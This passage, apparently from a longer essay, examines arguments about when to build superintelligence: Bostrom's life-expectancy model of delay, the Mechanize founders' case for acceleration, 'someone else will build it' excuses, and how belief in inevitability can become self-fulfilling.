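Barnett and colleagues would rather full automation came sooner. They expect it to produce medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today, and perhaps to end chronic pain. If they are right, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during a delay.

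About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh these deaths against the danger of AI. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease deciding whether to have risky surgery, since the patient is in danger either way.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If it arrives and goes well, medicine keeps their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises average life expectancy when

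(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance of catastrophe. This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, so that people had 60 years left, the limit would be 33 per cent.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then allows for a delay during which safety work reduces the danger. The table shows a simplified version, with numbers that are not Bostrom's. The risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, while each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year of waiting. The last column is the chance that someone alive today lives to see the launch and survives it.

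| Years of waiting | Risk of catastrophe at launch | Chance of living until launch | Chance of living through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 16% | 97.5% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 92.7% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 88.1% | 82.3% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 77.6% | 76.0% |

Three years is the best choice here. If safety work removed only a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, waiting even one year would reduce the chance to 79 per cent. Bostrom's fuller models also give delays typically under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow. The delays are longer if people care less about years in the distant future. He suggests it would often be best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, but warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

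The result depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist. Anyone who also cares about future generations will give more weight to the second column, where the risk keeps falling the longer people wait. His earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile from that point of view. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one critic expected people to quote the paper as general support for acceleration. The reply was that Bostrom would not endorse the paper's point of view "all-things-considered", though it might form part of a more complicated ethical view.

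In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom rejects the case for acceleration as "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 when he wrote this and could lose years of life to a delay, but he was more worried that AI would kill him before he turned 65.

The harm from delay also depends on what people could achieve without the most advanced AI. A treaty that allowed specialised medical AI would postpone fewer cures than one that stopped all AI research. The cures would also help only people who could afford them. Drago points out that Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, had estimated a one in three chance that within 20 years AGI would push wages below the level needed to survive, and a two in three chance that it would do so within 100. Mechanize expects taxes, investments and charity to support people instead. If that requires new institutions, a delay might help people build them before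 they need them.

### From "it will happen" to "I may build it"

Even if advanced AI were certain to arrive one day, it would not be pointless to have another forty years without it. Some people conclude that, because it will exist eventually, they might as well build it now. Borretti's *On Inevitability* compares this to saying "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" A person who knows they will die still has good reason to want another forty years.

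This refutes the inference, but Barnett and colleagues do not rely on it alone. They also argue that full automation would be good for people. If that is true, there is a reason to hurry whether or not automation is inevitable, but its inevitability would be no reason to hurry if it were bad for people.

Even if we were certain that AI will eventually dominate the world, most practical questions would remain open. Vinding notes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that this could happen gradually over centuries, and that domination could mean anything from a share of power in a democracy to total control. The dominant AI could also be people who had slowly replaced parts of their own brains. He suggests that improving institutions and values may be a promising way to influence such a future, even if that work isn't directly connected to today's AI.

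A more common justification is that if one developer refuses, another will build the same thing. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. A developer's refusal makes no difference only if others would build the technology just as soon and it would be just as safe or dangerous in their hands.

Leading developers are close behind one another, so one company's withdrawal now might delay advanced AI by only months. But small delays can add up. Suppose 100 equally productive researchers would need ten years to build a system. If one leaves and nobody replaces them, the work takes about 37 days longer. If the replacement is 90 per cent as productive, it takes about four days longer. There is no delay only if the replacement is just as good and would otherwise have contributed nothing to the work.

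Drago thinks good replacements are scarce. He writes that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add another 500 million to persuade him. A company would hardly pay that much for someone it could easily replace. This weakens the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, especially for the people whose skills matter most.

The excuse can also be true for each developer but false for the group. Suppose five companies can build a system, and each correctly says that the other four would continue if it stopped. If all five stopped, nobody would build the system. Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, so "someone else" may be a rival whose executives could sign the same agreement. With hundreds of capable developers, an agreement would be much harder to reach and the excuse would be stronger.

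Some developers say instead that they would build AI more safely than whoever would take their place. This is a better argument, because it gives a reason to prefer one builder to another. But it requires evidence that the developer is safer, and it fails if the developer's entry makes everyone else hurry.

None of this settles who is to blame. Someone who steals a bicycle that another thief would have taken a minute later has still stolen it, even though the owner is no worse off. Drago takes this view of AI and compares "the incentives made me do it" with "I was just following orders". A person who judges actions only by their results would disagree, but still have to show that the result would have been the same.

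### Whether belief helps to bring it about

Drago argues that nobody needs to work for an inevitable outcome, so he sees a contradiction in recruiting people to bring one about, as Barnett and colleagues do. He compares them to Karl Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history yet wrote a pamphlet urging workers to revolt, and to Calvin, who preached to convert people despite his doctrine of predestination.

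The charge is a little unfair, because a person can believe that something will happen eventually and still work to make it happen sooner. But then people can at least affect when it happens. If new engineers would bring full automation forward, engineers who stayed away would delay it.

The belief that superintelligence is inevitable gives AI executives a reason to build it first, and it also influences people with different goals. Borretti describes national security officials who conclude that their country must beat China, and AI safety researchers who try to make superintelligence safe before it arrives and may not consider trying to stop it. Each decision can be reasonable for someone who holds the belief, but together the three groups supply the money, political support and some of the expertise that make superintelligence more likely.

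How much belief matters depends on what the rivals want. In the first table of rival builders, each side did better by building, whatever the other did, so changing its expectations would not change its choice. In the stag hunt, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose both put that chance at 60 per cent, and a widely read essay persuades them that it is only 40. Both then build, and the essay's prediction comes true. An equally persuasive essay arguing the opposite could have kept them both from building.

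Calling a disaster inevitable can also be a way of asking people to prevent it. Hellman said nuclear war was "virtually inevitable" over a century, but only if countries continued on their present course, and he wanted his readers to change that course.
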